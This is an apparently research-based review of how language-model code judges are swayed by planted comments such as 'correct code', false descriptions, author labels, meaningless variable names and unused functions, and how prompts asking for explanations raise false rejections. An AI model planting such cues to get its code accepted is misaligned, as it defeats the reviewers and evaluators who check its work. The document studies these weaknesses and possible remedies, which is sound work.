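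By the same calculation, false descriptions reduced GPT-4o's discrimination more in each of the other four languages than in Python. Across all five, the average *d′* fell from 1.35 to 1.04. The loss is too consistent to be due to chance, so false descriptions made GPT-4o both stricter and somewhat worse at the task. The claim of correctness did not reduce discrimination, as the average *d′* with that comment was 1.43. This difference makes sense because a false account of a loop or a variable can mislead a judge that is trying to follow the program, whereas the words "correct code" don't describe how it works.

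A threshold shift can raise accuracy if the judge was too strict or too lenient to begin with. On unedited Python programs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were lenient (negative *c*), and the other four judges were strict. The claim of correctness lowered the accuracy of both lenient judges and raised the accuracy of all four strict ones, including Llama 3.1 70B, which went from 66.3% to 70.7%. If only overall accuracy were reported, the bias would look like an improvement in the strict judges. Writing "correct code" above every program is still not a good way to improve a judge, because the comment carried no information in this experiment, and telling the judge to be less strict would produce the same gain if it followed the instruction.

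### Larger models were not reliably more robust

Moon and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently less influenced by comments. Averaged over languages, false descriptions moved GPT-4o by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 16.1. They moved Llama 3.1 70B by 19.1 points and the 8B version by 11.7. The claim that the code was correct moved the larger Llama slightly less than the smaller one, by 24.7 points compared with 28.7.

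The Llama comparison is weaker than it looks because the 8B model accepted only 12% of correct Python programs before anyone added a comment. A false description couldn't lower that rate by more than 12 points, and it lowered it to 2%. On the *z* scale, which allows for this limit, false descriptions moved the threshold of the 8B model by about 0.8 and that of the 70B model by about 0.6. The 0.8 is imprecise because it comes from a handful of accepted programs, but it means the comparison no longer gives a reason to think the smaller Llama is more robust. The two GPT models moved by similar amounts on that scale (0.7 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini).

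Training on code didn't help either. CodeLlama 34B accepted most unedited Python programs, both correct and incorrect. When a comment claimed the code was correct, it accepted every correct program and 98% of the incorrect ones. When a comment admitted inexperience, it accepted 46% of the correct programs and 44% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. CodeLlama 7B's acceptance rate changed by only about 4 points on average, but this is weak evidence that it resists such comments, because it accepted 95% of correct programs and 89% of incorrect ones before any edit.

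All of these models are old by the standards of 2026. More recent evidence comes from the July 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench, in which Jiang and colleagues found every judge sensitive to misleading comments. Their judges date from 2025, but they include reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the problem isn't limited to models that answer quickly.

### Can a comment be fair evidence?

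One could argue that a judge is using evidence when it becomes stricter because the comment above a function describes a different task. Comments exist to tell readers what the author meant, so the mismatch may mean that the author misunderstood the assignment, and a sensible reviewer would look harder for mistakes.

The objection has some force, because a judge often has no separate description of the task, for instance when it reviews an old function in a large project. The comment may then be the only statement of what the function should do, and a mismatch between comment and code is a good sign that one of them is wrong. For example, the faulty function `common` from earlier sorts a list and then loses the order. A comment describing the output as sorted would help a judge find the bug.

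But the judges in this experiment did have the task description, and whether a contest program is correct doesn't depend on what its author believed about it. The comment could be useful evidence only to a judge that was unsure what the code does, and its weight should then depend on how often such comments accompany correct programs compared with incorrect ones.

The bell-curve model makes it possible to work out how much weight GPT-4o in effect gave the comments. A judge that wants to be right as often as possible should say "correct" when that is the more likely verdict. Its best threshold satisfies

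*d′* × *c* = ln(odds that the program is incorrect)

where the odds are those that the judge would give before reading the code. On Python, the false description raised the left side from −0.47 to +0.40. That corresponds to multiplying the odds of an incorrect program by about 2.4. The words "correct code" multiplied the odds of a correct program by about 1.7. In other words, GPT-4o behaved as if false descriptions were 2.4 times as common on incorrect programs as on correct ones. In the experiment they were equally common on both, so the right factor was 1.

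A factor of 2.4 isn't absurd for real software, where a confused comment may well go with confused code. But a developer who understands the code can also leave a misleading comment by changing a function and forgetting to update the comment. *CODECRASH* (2025), an early version of a study of how models read code, cites such inconsistencies in real projects as a motive for its experiments. The factor for "correct code" is harder to defend, because someone who writes a wrong program usually thinks it's right and could just as easily write those words. Programmers can also plant such comments deliberately.

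The published version of that study gives better evidence against the objection. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of programs, using 1,279 questions. The author's intention has no bearing on that task, because it doesn't change what the code prints. Performance still fell by 23.2% on average, which Lam and colleagues attributed to the models relying on natural-language cues instead of working through the code. When the models reasoned step by step, the average drop was smaller, at 13.8%, but they still relied on text that could only mislead them.

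The judges' explanations in Moon and colleagues' experiment don't look like careful weighing of evidence either. In one problem, *N* people travel through six cities using five kinds of transport, each with its own capacity. A correct program finds the smallest capacity *m*, divides *N* by *m*, rounds up, subtracts 1, adds 5 and prints the result. One judge accepted this program and explained the formula properly. After Moon and colleagues added false comments, the judge rejected the program, repeated a comment's false claim about the ship's capacity, and stated that the correct formula should end in + 4, which is equivalent to the program's − 1 + 5. It made the same mistake with a comment attributing the program to a novice.

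In the other direction, a judge assessed a program that should calculate how many power strips somebody needs to get a given number of sockets. The program sometimes prints 0 when the answer is 1, and the judge correctly rejected it. When the program began with the comment "correct code", the judge noticed the same fault and remarked that the output should logically be 1, but accepted the program anyway. The comment changed the judge's verdict even though the judge still found the bug, as one would expect from a threshold shift. The researchers picked these two examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often either kind of case occurs.

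### Text around the code

Besides the comments in the code, a review tool may give a judge the author's name, a description of the change or the result of an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied this surrounding text while keeping the code fixed, and asked eight models (five open-source and three proprietary) whether programs in three languages had security flaws.

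Each piece of text had a reassuring and an alarming version. One pair described the code's author as either a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of bug hunters, or a newly hired junior developer. Another gave an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable". A third worded the task as a routine check or a hunt for threats. The team measured how much a model's rates of flagging flawed code and safe code differed between the two versions. On their summary measure, the task wording had the largest effect, averaging 33.2%, followed by the earlier verdict at 23.5% and the author label at 18.4%.

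The remarks affected all eight models, though a few shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected, for example by becoming more suspicious of the senior engineer. Models were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible when recognising a flaw required understanding what the code does as when the flaw had a recognisable surface pattern. This fits the idea that judges rely on remarks about the code when they can't decide from the code itself.

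The text hardly changed how well the models detected flaws. Shahriar and colleagues found that it changed the rates of detections and false alarms by nearly equal amounts, while precision, the share of flagged programs that really are flawed, stayed almost the same. Suppose a model flags 60% of flawed programs and 30% of safe ones, and an alarming label raises both rates by 10 points. With equal numbers of flawed and safe programs, precision goes from 67% to 64%, so the extra warnings are no more reliable than the old ones. The models also often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" but could not identify the actual flaw.

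This newer work, on a different task, shows the same threshold shift as Moon and colleagues' figures. Shahriar and colleagues' author labels had a clearer effect than Moon and colleagues' claims of expertise, but the effects can't be compared directly because Shahriar and colleagues compared a senior author with a junior one, while Moon and colleagues compared an expert with no comment at all. Shahriar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the best models have become resistant to hostile comments inside code, which seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that all their judges were sensitive to comments. The disagreement may come from differences in the models or the kinds of comment tested.

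### Asking the judge to write tests first

If comments distract a judge from what the program does, having it work through specific inputs might help. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. The model first read only the task description and wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and the expected output. It then received the task, the program and the tests, and decided whether the program was correct.

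The model still judged the code without running it, because the prompt told it to reason through what the program would do with each test input. It could get an expected output wrong in the first step and the program's behaviour wrong in the second.

The change in each rate, in percentage points, was as follows:

| Added comment | Correct accepted, direct | Correct accepted, with tests | Incorrect rejected, direct | Incorrect rejected, with tests |
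|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | +8.4 | +8.1 | −11.7 | −6.7 |
| Claim of expertise | +1.7 | +3.6 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| Admission of inexperience | −3.7 | −0.6 | +4.3 | −0.7 |
| False description | −10.8 | −3.3 | +13.0 | +3.4 |

The tests removed most of the effect of false descriptions, cutting the shift in *c* from 0.36 to 0.10. This is plausible, because the model wrote the tests before it saw the program or its comments, and so had its own record of what the task required. They reduced the effect of the claim of correctness much less, from 0.32 to 0.21, as that claim doesn't misstate the task.

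Measured by accuracy, the test-writing prompt did more harm than the bias it was meant to correct. On programs without any added comment, it lowered average accuracy from 71.6% to 66.75%. Acceptance of correct programs fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, while rejection of incorrect ones rose only from 63.5% to 69.7%. Discrimination dropped from 1.18 to 0.87, so the judge had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, not just stricter. Even when the program contained a false description, direct judging was more accurate than judging with imagined tests, at 72.7% compared with 66.9%.

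A comment can't change a program's output, so none of the four cues would affect a verdict based only on the outputs from running tests. That verdict would depend instead on whether the model had written good tests with the right expected answers.

### Removing the comments

A simpler remedy is to delete every comment before the judge sees the program. This works completely for the cues in Moon and colleagues' experiment. Their baseline programs had no comments, so deleting the added ones restores the original text and, apart from random variation, the original verdict. It is still unclear how much useful information is lost when every comment is deleted.

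In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges the same pairs of programs in three forms: the coding model's whole response including its explanations, the code with comments, and the code alone. The comments were the coding models' own, unaltered. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the whole response, 70.3% with commented code and 69.3% with bare code.

Ten of the 12 judges did worse without comments. The loss was largest for RM-R1-14B, a reasoning model trained as a judge, which fell from 65.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, lost 0.6 points. Two judges improved, Claude 4 Sonnet from 78.0% to 79.3% and QwQ-32B from 73.9% to 74.4%. Jiang and colleagues call the overall decline significant and recommend keeping the whole response. But the decline of one point is small compared with the shifts that a planted or outdated comment can cause. The whole response also isn't best for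 every judge, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with commented code and slightly worse with the whole response.

The judge compared programs in pairs, so the one-point loss from removing comments is an estimate of how much comments help it tell better programs from worse ones. It doesn't show how removing comments would change a judge's threshold for accepting a program when it assesses one at a time.

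Removing comments seems worthwhile for contest-style problems, where the task description states everything the program must do, whenever the judge can't trust whoever wrote the comments. It is riskier where the comments are the only record of what the code should do. It also doesn't remove author labels or earlier verdicts, which reach the judge from outside the program. It is unsuitable for judging readability, since the comments are part of the work under review.

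## Variable names, unused code and the failure to trace what a program does

A tool can strip the comments from a program before a judge reads it, but it can't remove the names, because the program won't run without them. The last two cues Moon and colleagues tested were meaningless variable names and functions the program never calls.

### Random names made most judges more lenient

For the renaming test, the team replaced the names of variables and parameters with random strings of 24 letters. A variable called `total` might become `qXvRtbLmwZkeYpHsNcJdUfGa`. A person would find the result horrible to read, yet all six judges became more likely to call a Python program correct:

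| Judge | Correct accepted, before and after | Incorrect rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7%, 87.3% | 63.1%, 55.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2%, 43.0% | 92.7%, 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7%, 84.3% | 63.5%, 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2%, 73.0% | 80.7%, 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0%, 50.0% | 83.5%, 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0%, 19.0% | 94.7%, 92.8% |

Results in the other languages were less uniform, but about 80% of all the changes were toward leniency. Averaged over the six judges and five languages, acceptance of correct programs rose by only 1.9 percentage points, while rejection of incorrect ones fell by 4.9.

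The uneven change suggests that the judges also got slightly worse at telling the two kinds of program apart. Discrimination *d′*, calculated from the published percentages and averaged over the five languages, fell from 1.35 to 1.22 for GPT-4o, from 1.24 to 1.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1.23 to 1.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of judge and language, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

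Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the random names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. One-letter names made the judge stricter than the programmers' own names did. Two-letter names made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length, up to 48 letters. The team suggests that the judge may treat long names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. But long names also make the program longer, and perhaps the judge just favours longer programs.

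### Unused functions and the length of a program

For the last cue, the team took correct solutions to other beginners' problems and added one to the top of each program as a function that is never called. A single unused function had no consistent effect. On Python, it made GPT-4o stricter, lowering its acceptance of correct programs from 84.7% to 77.7%, but it made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. On Java, Llama 3.1 70B accepted fewer correct programs and also rejected fewer incorrect ones.

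Increasing the number of functions had a clearer effect. The results below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. The threshold *c* is again calculated from the percentages, and lower values mean a more lenient judge.

| Unused functions | Length of correct programs, relative to the original | Correct accepted | Incorrect rejected | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 63.5% | −0.24 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6% | 56.8% | −0.36 |
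| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 60.3% | −0.34 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 49.8% | −0.52 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2% | 44.9% | −0.66 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3% | 46.7% | −0.66 |

With eight unused functions added, the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect programs. Discrimination was 1.16, nearly the same as the original 1.18, so the change was almost entirely a shift in threshold. This shift was 0.42, larger than the 0.32 shift that the comment "correct code" caused in the same judge.

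Moon and colleagues connect this with length bias in prose. They suggest that adding a single unused function had mixed effects because the extra length counted in the program's favour, while the function's irrelevance made the judge doubt the whole program. The parallel with prose is reasonable, since the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both preferred padded answers in Soumik's tests. But that padding was at least about the question, whereas the eight unused functions were unrelated to the task, however well written.

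The team acknowledges that the experiment can't separate length from apparent complexity, since adding functions increases both. Another possible explanation is that the added functions made the programmer look skilled, since they all came from correct submissions. One could test these explanations by adding the same amount of text with less content, or by adding functions with obvious mistakes.

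### Going by the names instead of following the steps

Names and comments probably affect judges because a language model predicts what a program does partly from its words, instead of working through the instructions one at a time. This short function shows the difference. It receives a list with a 1 for each wet day and a 0 for each dry one.

```python
def longest_wet_spell(days):
    longest = 0
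    spell = 0
    for wet in days:
        if wet:
            spell = spell + 1
            longest = max(longest, spell)
        else:
            spell = 0
    return longest
```

Take the input 1, 1, 0, 1. Following the steps means keeping track of two numbers:

| Day | `spell` | `longest` |
|---|---|---|
| wet | 1 | 1 |
| wet | 2 | 2 |
| dry | 0 | 2 |
| wet | 1 | 2 |

The function returns 2. A reader who skipped the table, and just looked for the longest wet spell in the list, would also get 2. Now the same function with different names:

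```python
def count_wet_days(days):
    total = 0
    today = 0
    for wet in days:
        if wet:
            today = today + 1
            total = max(total, today)
        else:
            today = 0
    return total
```

Every step is unchanged, so the table is the same and the function still returns 2. But a reader who relies on the names now counts the wet days and answers 3.

If the task was to count the wet days, the program is wrong under either set of names. A judge that relies on the names would correctly reject the first version, whose name describes a different task, but wrongly accept the second. If the task was to find the longest wet spell, the same judge would correctly accept the first version but wrongly reject the second. A judge that traced the steps would be right in all four cases.

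Programmers usually choose names that fit, so a model trained on their code learns that a function called `count_wet_days` probably counts wet days. Relying on names is therefore usually accurate, but it causes errors in the cases where a judge is most useful, when the name and the code disagree.

### Predicting what a program returns

*CODECRASH* tests this habit more directly than judging does, by giving 17 models a program and an input and asking for the output. The models include all six main judges from the experiments on comments and names. Of the study's questions, 800 use short artificial functions from the CruxEval benchmark, all named `f`. The other 479 use solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, taken from LiveCodeBench, with meaningful function names.

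The team first removed all comments and standardised the layout. It then changed each program in one of several ways and ran the result to check that the program still worked. An early version of the study gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered without reasoning first:

| Change | CruxEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names such as `Var_1` | 2.4 | 8.2 |
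| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False messages for the program to print | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Generic names lowered scores much more on LiveCodeBench, where functions originally had meaningful names, than on CruxEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.7 on CruxEval. The irrelevant code included branches that can never run and infinitely recursive functions that the rest of the program never calls, so it resembles the unused functions in the judging experiment.

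Reasoning step by step helped most with false hints, cutting the average loss from about 20% of the original score to 6%. This fits the explanation, since writing out the steps forces the model to do at least some of the tracing. Telling a model to ignore comments did little by itself. GPT-4o, answering directly on LiveCodeBench, scored 64.5% on the clean programs, 45.7% with false comments and 45.9% when also told to ignore them. The instruction worked better combined with step-by-step reasoning, where it raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on the clean programs.

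The study also tested the reverse task, in which the model is given an output and must find an input that produces it. False comments slightly raised the average score on this task. Many inputs can be correct, and the team found that false comments sometimes led a model to skip parts of the code that it didn't need to trace. A model can therefore find a correct input without understanding the program.

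*CODECRASH* includes three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All three scored above 93% on the clean programs, and generic names, rewritten conditions and irrelevant code together lowered their scores by less than two points. If the same holds for judging, strange names and unused functions should have little effect on reasoning models. However, the programs were short, and the nearly perfect scores on the clean versions suggest that these models could trace them easily.

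False hints lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but by 11 to 28 points for o3-mini. More reasoning made o3-mini do worse on LiveCodeBench, where it lost 20 points at its low setting and 28 at its high one. The other two models kept their accuracy by producing more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). DeepSeek-R1's average on LiveCodeBench rose from 906 tokens to 2,597. QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 questions. On one of them, it worked out the right output early, kept rechecking it because of the false hint, and ended up writing "Hmm" over and over.

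### When names and structure point to different answers

Models may lose accuracy after renaming only because a useful clue has gone. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether names also mislead models by giving programs the names from an unrelated program and checking whether the models' answers moved towards that other program. They call excessive reliance on names "lexical overemphasis" or, less formally, "lexical superstition".

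The main experiments used the original names, similar names, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and borrowed names, while keeping each program's structure the same. The team tested four general or code models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. It also tested several smaller models, but no reasoning models.

In one task, the model had to choose which of two descriptions matched a function. The wrong one described the program that had supplied the borrowed names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with both the original names and placeholders. With borrowed names, its accuracy fell to 76.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell to 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

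Borrowed names also made models worse at finishing programs, reducing the rate of working completions by 17% to 34% relative to the original rate. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that computes the average distance of some numbers from their mean. It completed the function correctly with the original names or placeholders. When the names came from a program that counts even and odd digits, it wrote code to count even and odd numbers, even though the line just above computed a mean.

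Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time and asked for a summary of the code. Changing the function's name lowered the quality of the summary most, followed by the names of parameters and then local variables. The function's name occurred only about once per program, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. This result agrees with the large losses on LiveCodeBench and the small ones on CruxEval.

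The team also found a task in which names had little effect. It picked 317 variables whose type (a number, a piece of text, a list and so on) a reader could work out from the nearby code, and asked three models for the type. Replacing the original names with placeholders or misleading names changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, in no consistent direction, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So models can use the code when the evidence is close by and easy to read, but they seem to rely on names when finding the answer means following the program further.

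Telling the models that the names might be false, and having them substitute neutral names before answering, improved some of their summaries but did not fully offset the effect of the false names. Training small models on code with placeholder names made them better on code with borrowed names but slightly worse on code with good names.

Human programmers also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find certain faults faster, though the benefit depended on the task and on experience. They also cite work on "beacons", familiar pieces of code that programmers use to guess what a program does, which found that misleading beacons can give programmers a false first interpretation. A person can then correct that interpretation by looking up the documentation or running the code, but an execution-free judge can't run code. Shen and colleagues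 don't claim that people and models differ in kind.

### From misreading a program to misjudging it

Of these results, only those from the experiments by Moon and colleagues concern judging code, while those on predicting outputs, matching descriptions and finishing programs concern understanding it. A judge has to understand a program to judge it well, so poor understanding should lead to bad verdicts, but it doesn't by itself determine whether they will be too lenient or too strict.

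There is some direct evidence linking variable names to the failure to trace a program. In an example from Moon and colleagues, a judge accepted an incorrect program with renamed variables because it had misread the code, whereas a judge shown the comment "correct code" could find the bug and still accept the program. This is only one case of renaming, but it is what one would expect if the judge had been relying on the names to follow the code.

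Six models appear in both studies, so comparing them gives a broader check. The middle column below shows how many points each model lost in predicting LiveCodeBench outputs when the names became generic. The last column shows how much more often it accepted programs with random names when acting as a judge, averaged over correct and incorrect programs in five languages.

| Model | Loss in predicting outputs | Rise in acceptance as a judge |
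|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The two models whose understanding depended most on names also became the most lenient judges without them, and the rest follow in nearly the same order. Six models are too few to prove anything, and the pattern doesn't appear with the CruxEval questions, where renaming lowered every model's score by less than three points. Still, the pattern suggests that the effect of renaming on judges is related to how they understand code.

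Other judging results are harder to explain this way. Reliance on names doesn't explain why the words "correct code" sway judges, since those words don't describe the program. It also doesn't explain the effect of the eight unused functions, which left discrimination almost unchanged. Model size also relates to robustness differently in the two settings. In *CODECRASH*, larger models were usually more robust than smaller ones from the same family, whereas larger judges were not reliably harder to sway.

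Harmless edits can also affect a model's performance without changing any words. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, on code that describes hardware. Adding redundant parentheses made them fail on 21.8% and 27.0% of the items they had previously got right, which was more than renaming did.

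### Why meaningless names could raise acceptance

In one task from Shen and colleagues, a model sees a single description and answers yes or no to whether the code matches it. GPT-4o-mini recognised 76.5% of the true matches with the original names but only 59.5% with placeholders. We would expect such a drop if good names help a model understand a program. In the judging experiment, however, the same model accepted slightly more of the correct Python programs after renaming, and also more of the incorrect ones.

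The two tasks require different kinds of evidence. In the matching task, the false descriptions came from random other functions, so a model could say yes when the code resembled the description, and good names make that resemblance easier to see. A wrong contest program usually resembles its problem description closely, because its author was trying to solve the problem, so a judge has to find a fault. Names that are hard to follow make both resemblances and faults harder to find, which would lower acceptance in the matching task and raise it when judging contest programs.

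Accurate names can also reveal a fault. If a program is supposed to count wet days, a function called `longest_wet_spell` gives the judge good reason to suspect an error, and replacing the name with gibberish removes that clue. This would explain why renaming affected verdicts on incorrect programs more than on correct ones, and why the judges that relied most on names became the most lenient. However, nobody has tested this explanation directly.

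The kind of name probably also matters. By their description, Moon and colleagues changed the names of variables and parameters but not those of functions, which seem to be the most informative. Many contest programs also have few informative names. The short program about six cities, for example, defines no functions and calls its main variables `N` and `neck`. Random names may therefore have removed little useful information from such programs while making them a good deal longer.

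Program length is needed to explain the results for one-letter names. These names are no more informative than longer random ones, so a judge that merely failed to find faults should have become more lenient with them too, but it became stricter. If the judge also favours longer programs, it would be stricter with one-letter names and more lenient with 48-letter ones. Length can't explain all the results, because GPT-4o also became stricter when one unused function made the average correct Python program about 70% longer. An experimenter could separate the effect of uninformative names from that of length by using short random names and making up the missing length with something empty, such as blank lines.

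Neutral names can also help a model on some items and hurt it on others. In the hardware study, they raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points overall, but the model failed on 19.5% of the items it had got right with the original names. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* suggests that neutral names remove misleading clues from some programs and useful ones from others.

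Having the judge write test cases before it saw the program removed most of the effect of false descriptions, but it helped much less with random names and unused code. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, it reduced the threshold shift caused by random names from 0.24 to 0.18 and didn't reduce the shift caused by a single unused function at all. Random names contain no false information for the test cases to contradict. A tool can often find and delete unused functions before the judge reads the program, but it can't replace random names with good ones so easily.

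## Rejecting correct code, and why asking for explanations can make it worse

Code judges often reject correct programs for faults they don't have. Such false alarms already waste time on software projects. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws with language models, reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as flaws below 5%.

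Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only correct programs. When asked only for a yes or no, the three models accepted between 52% and 78% of the HumanEval solutions. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 52.4% to 11.0%. Because the test included no incorrect programs, it can't show whether GPT-4o became worse at telling correct code from incorrect code or just stricter.

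### Three prompts and two kinds of error

The follow-up study fills this gap. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct solution with a buggy version of it, which gave over 1,400 programs. The tasks come from HumanEval, MBPP (a collection of short Python exercises) and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms with known defects). Five judges assessed every program with three prompts:

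- a bare verdict, yes or no
- a verdict followed by a short explanation
- a verdict followed, if the answer was no, by an explanation and a corrected program

Each cell below gives the error rates for the three prompts in that order, in percent.

| Judge | HumanEval, correct rejected | HumanEval, buggy accepted | MBPP, correct rejected | MBPP, buggy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2, 58.5, 73.2 | 2.4, 0, 0 | 35.9, 74.1, 87.9 | 3.7, 0, near 0 |
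| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2, 34.1, 36.0 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 | 58.5, 55.7, 62.3 | 6.6, 6.9, 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6, 23.2, 34.1 | 8.5, 7.3, 5.5 | 34.7, 35.1, 39.6 | 10.3, 11.1, 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3, 86.6, 84.1 | 17.1, 6.7, 6.1 | 74.7, 91.9, 88.2 | 3.6, 0.4, 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9, 31.1, 48.8 | 6.7, 14.6, 4.9 | 60.9, 47.8, 74.3 | 5.3, 7.1, 4.3 |

GPT-4o shows the effect most clearly. On MBPP, the longest prompt raised its false rejections from 184 to 451, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. A team using that prompt would reject 267 more correct programs to stop at most 19 bad ones.

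Asking only for an explanation affected the judges differently. Llama rejected far more correct programs, Mistral became more lenient, and Gemini's false rejection rate changed by less than three points. When the prompt also required a fix, every judge rejected correct programs more often than with the bare prompt, on both benchmarks.

Claude's rejection rate for correct HumanEval solutions rose from 26.2% to 34.1% when the prompt asked for an explanation, and to 36.0% when it also asked for a fix. This rise is less certain than it looks, because Jin and Chen report that Claude rejected 46.0% of the same solutions in a later experiment with the longest prompt. That 10-point difference between two results for the same prompt is about as large as the difference between the shortest and longest prompts. The same doubt doesn't apply to GPT-4o's much larger rise, because its rates with the longest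 prompt were similar in the two experiments, at 73.2% and 70.7%.

For Claude and GPT-4o, the longer prompts mainly raised the threshold for accepting code. Calculated from the HumanEval percentages, Claude's *c* rose from 0.67 to 0.92 when the prompt asked for an explanation and to 1.07 when it asked for a fix, while its discrimination *d′* stayed between 2.6 and 2.9. GPT-4o's *c* rose from 0.67 to roughly 1.5 and 1.7, but its *d′* with the longer prompts is hard to estimate because it accepted no buggy programs at all. Llama became stricter and also worse at telling correct code from buggy code, with its *d′* falling from 0.77 to 0.39 when the prompt asked for an explanation. All five judges were already strict with the bare prompt, so becoming stricter had no benefit for most of them.

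### The faults that judges claim to find

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the judge gave. Four reasons account for 87% of them. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the correct one-line version of `common`, which returns `sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`.

| Reason | Share | What a judge might write about `common` |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic, often with no example | 48.2% | "The algorithm does not properly compare the lists." |
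| Invented requirement | 14.1% | "It should raise an error if the lists share nothing." |
| Supposed boundary error | 13.2% | "It fails when one of the lists is empty." |
| Misread task | 11.7% | "An element that both lists contain twice should appear twice." |

The complaint about empty lists is wrong. If `l1` is empty, its set is empty, so the intersection is empty too, and `sorted` correctly returns an empty list. But programs often fail on edge cases, and a judge that hasn't traced the code may mistake this general risk for a fault in this one. Jin and Chen suggest that judges are doing this when they report boundary errors in correct code.

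Judges less often reject correct programs over imagined crashes. A judge might object that `common` crashes when it receives Python's empty value `None` instead of a list. This is true, but the task promises two lists, so it is no reason to reject the program. The judges mostly claimed that correct programs would give wrong results and rarely complained about style, speed or rounding, so telling them to ignore style would prevent few false rejections.

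Some of the explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each explanation with its verdict. GPT-4o's own answers contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini's answers contained 147, and in 88% of them it accepted a program and then described a fault in it.

When the judges correctly rejected a buggy program, they nearly always described the symptom correctly, but they named the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In one example, a function should count the digits of a number, but its loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge identified this condition and gave the correct one, but its explanation was marked wrong because it called the bug "missing" logic rather than a wrong value. The low scores therefore partly reflect strict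 labelling. The explanation also contained a more serious mistake that the scoring did not catch. The judge said the loop stops too early for both 12345 and 11223305. If the loop removes one digit at a time, as such functions normally do, this is true only for 12345, which becomes 12. The number 11223305 never becomes 12, so the loop runs forever.

### Reading the mistakes by hand

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, examined such errors without using a model to classify them. Eight judges, from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to GPT-4-turbo, assessed 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the same eight models. For each judge, the researchers randomly selected 15 false rejections and 15 false acceptances and worked out what had gone wrong.

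In 33% of the false rejections, the judge made something up, criticising statements that weren't in the function or complaining that the function lacked a feature it had. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood the code. Less often, it objected to a function it couldn't see, such as one from Java's standard library, or rejected a program for being inefficient. Three of the eight judges gave verdicts almost unrelated to the test results, and each contributed as many cases as GPT-4-turbo, so these percentages describe weak judges as much as strong ones.

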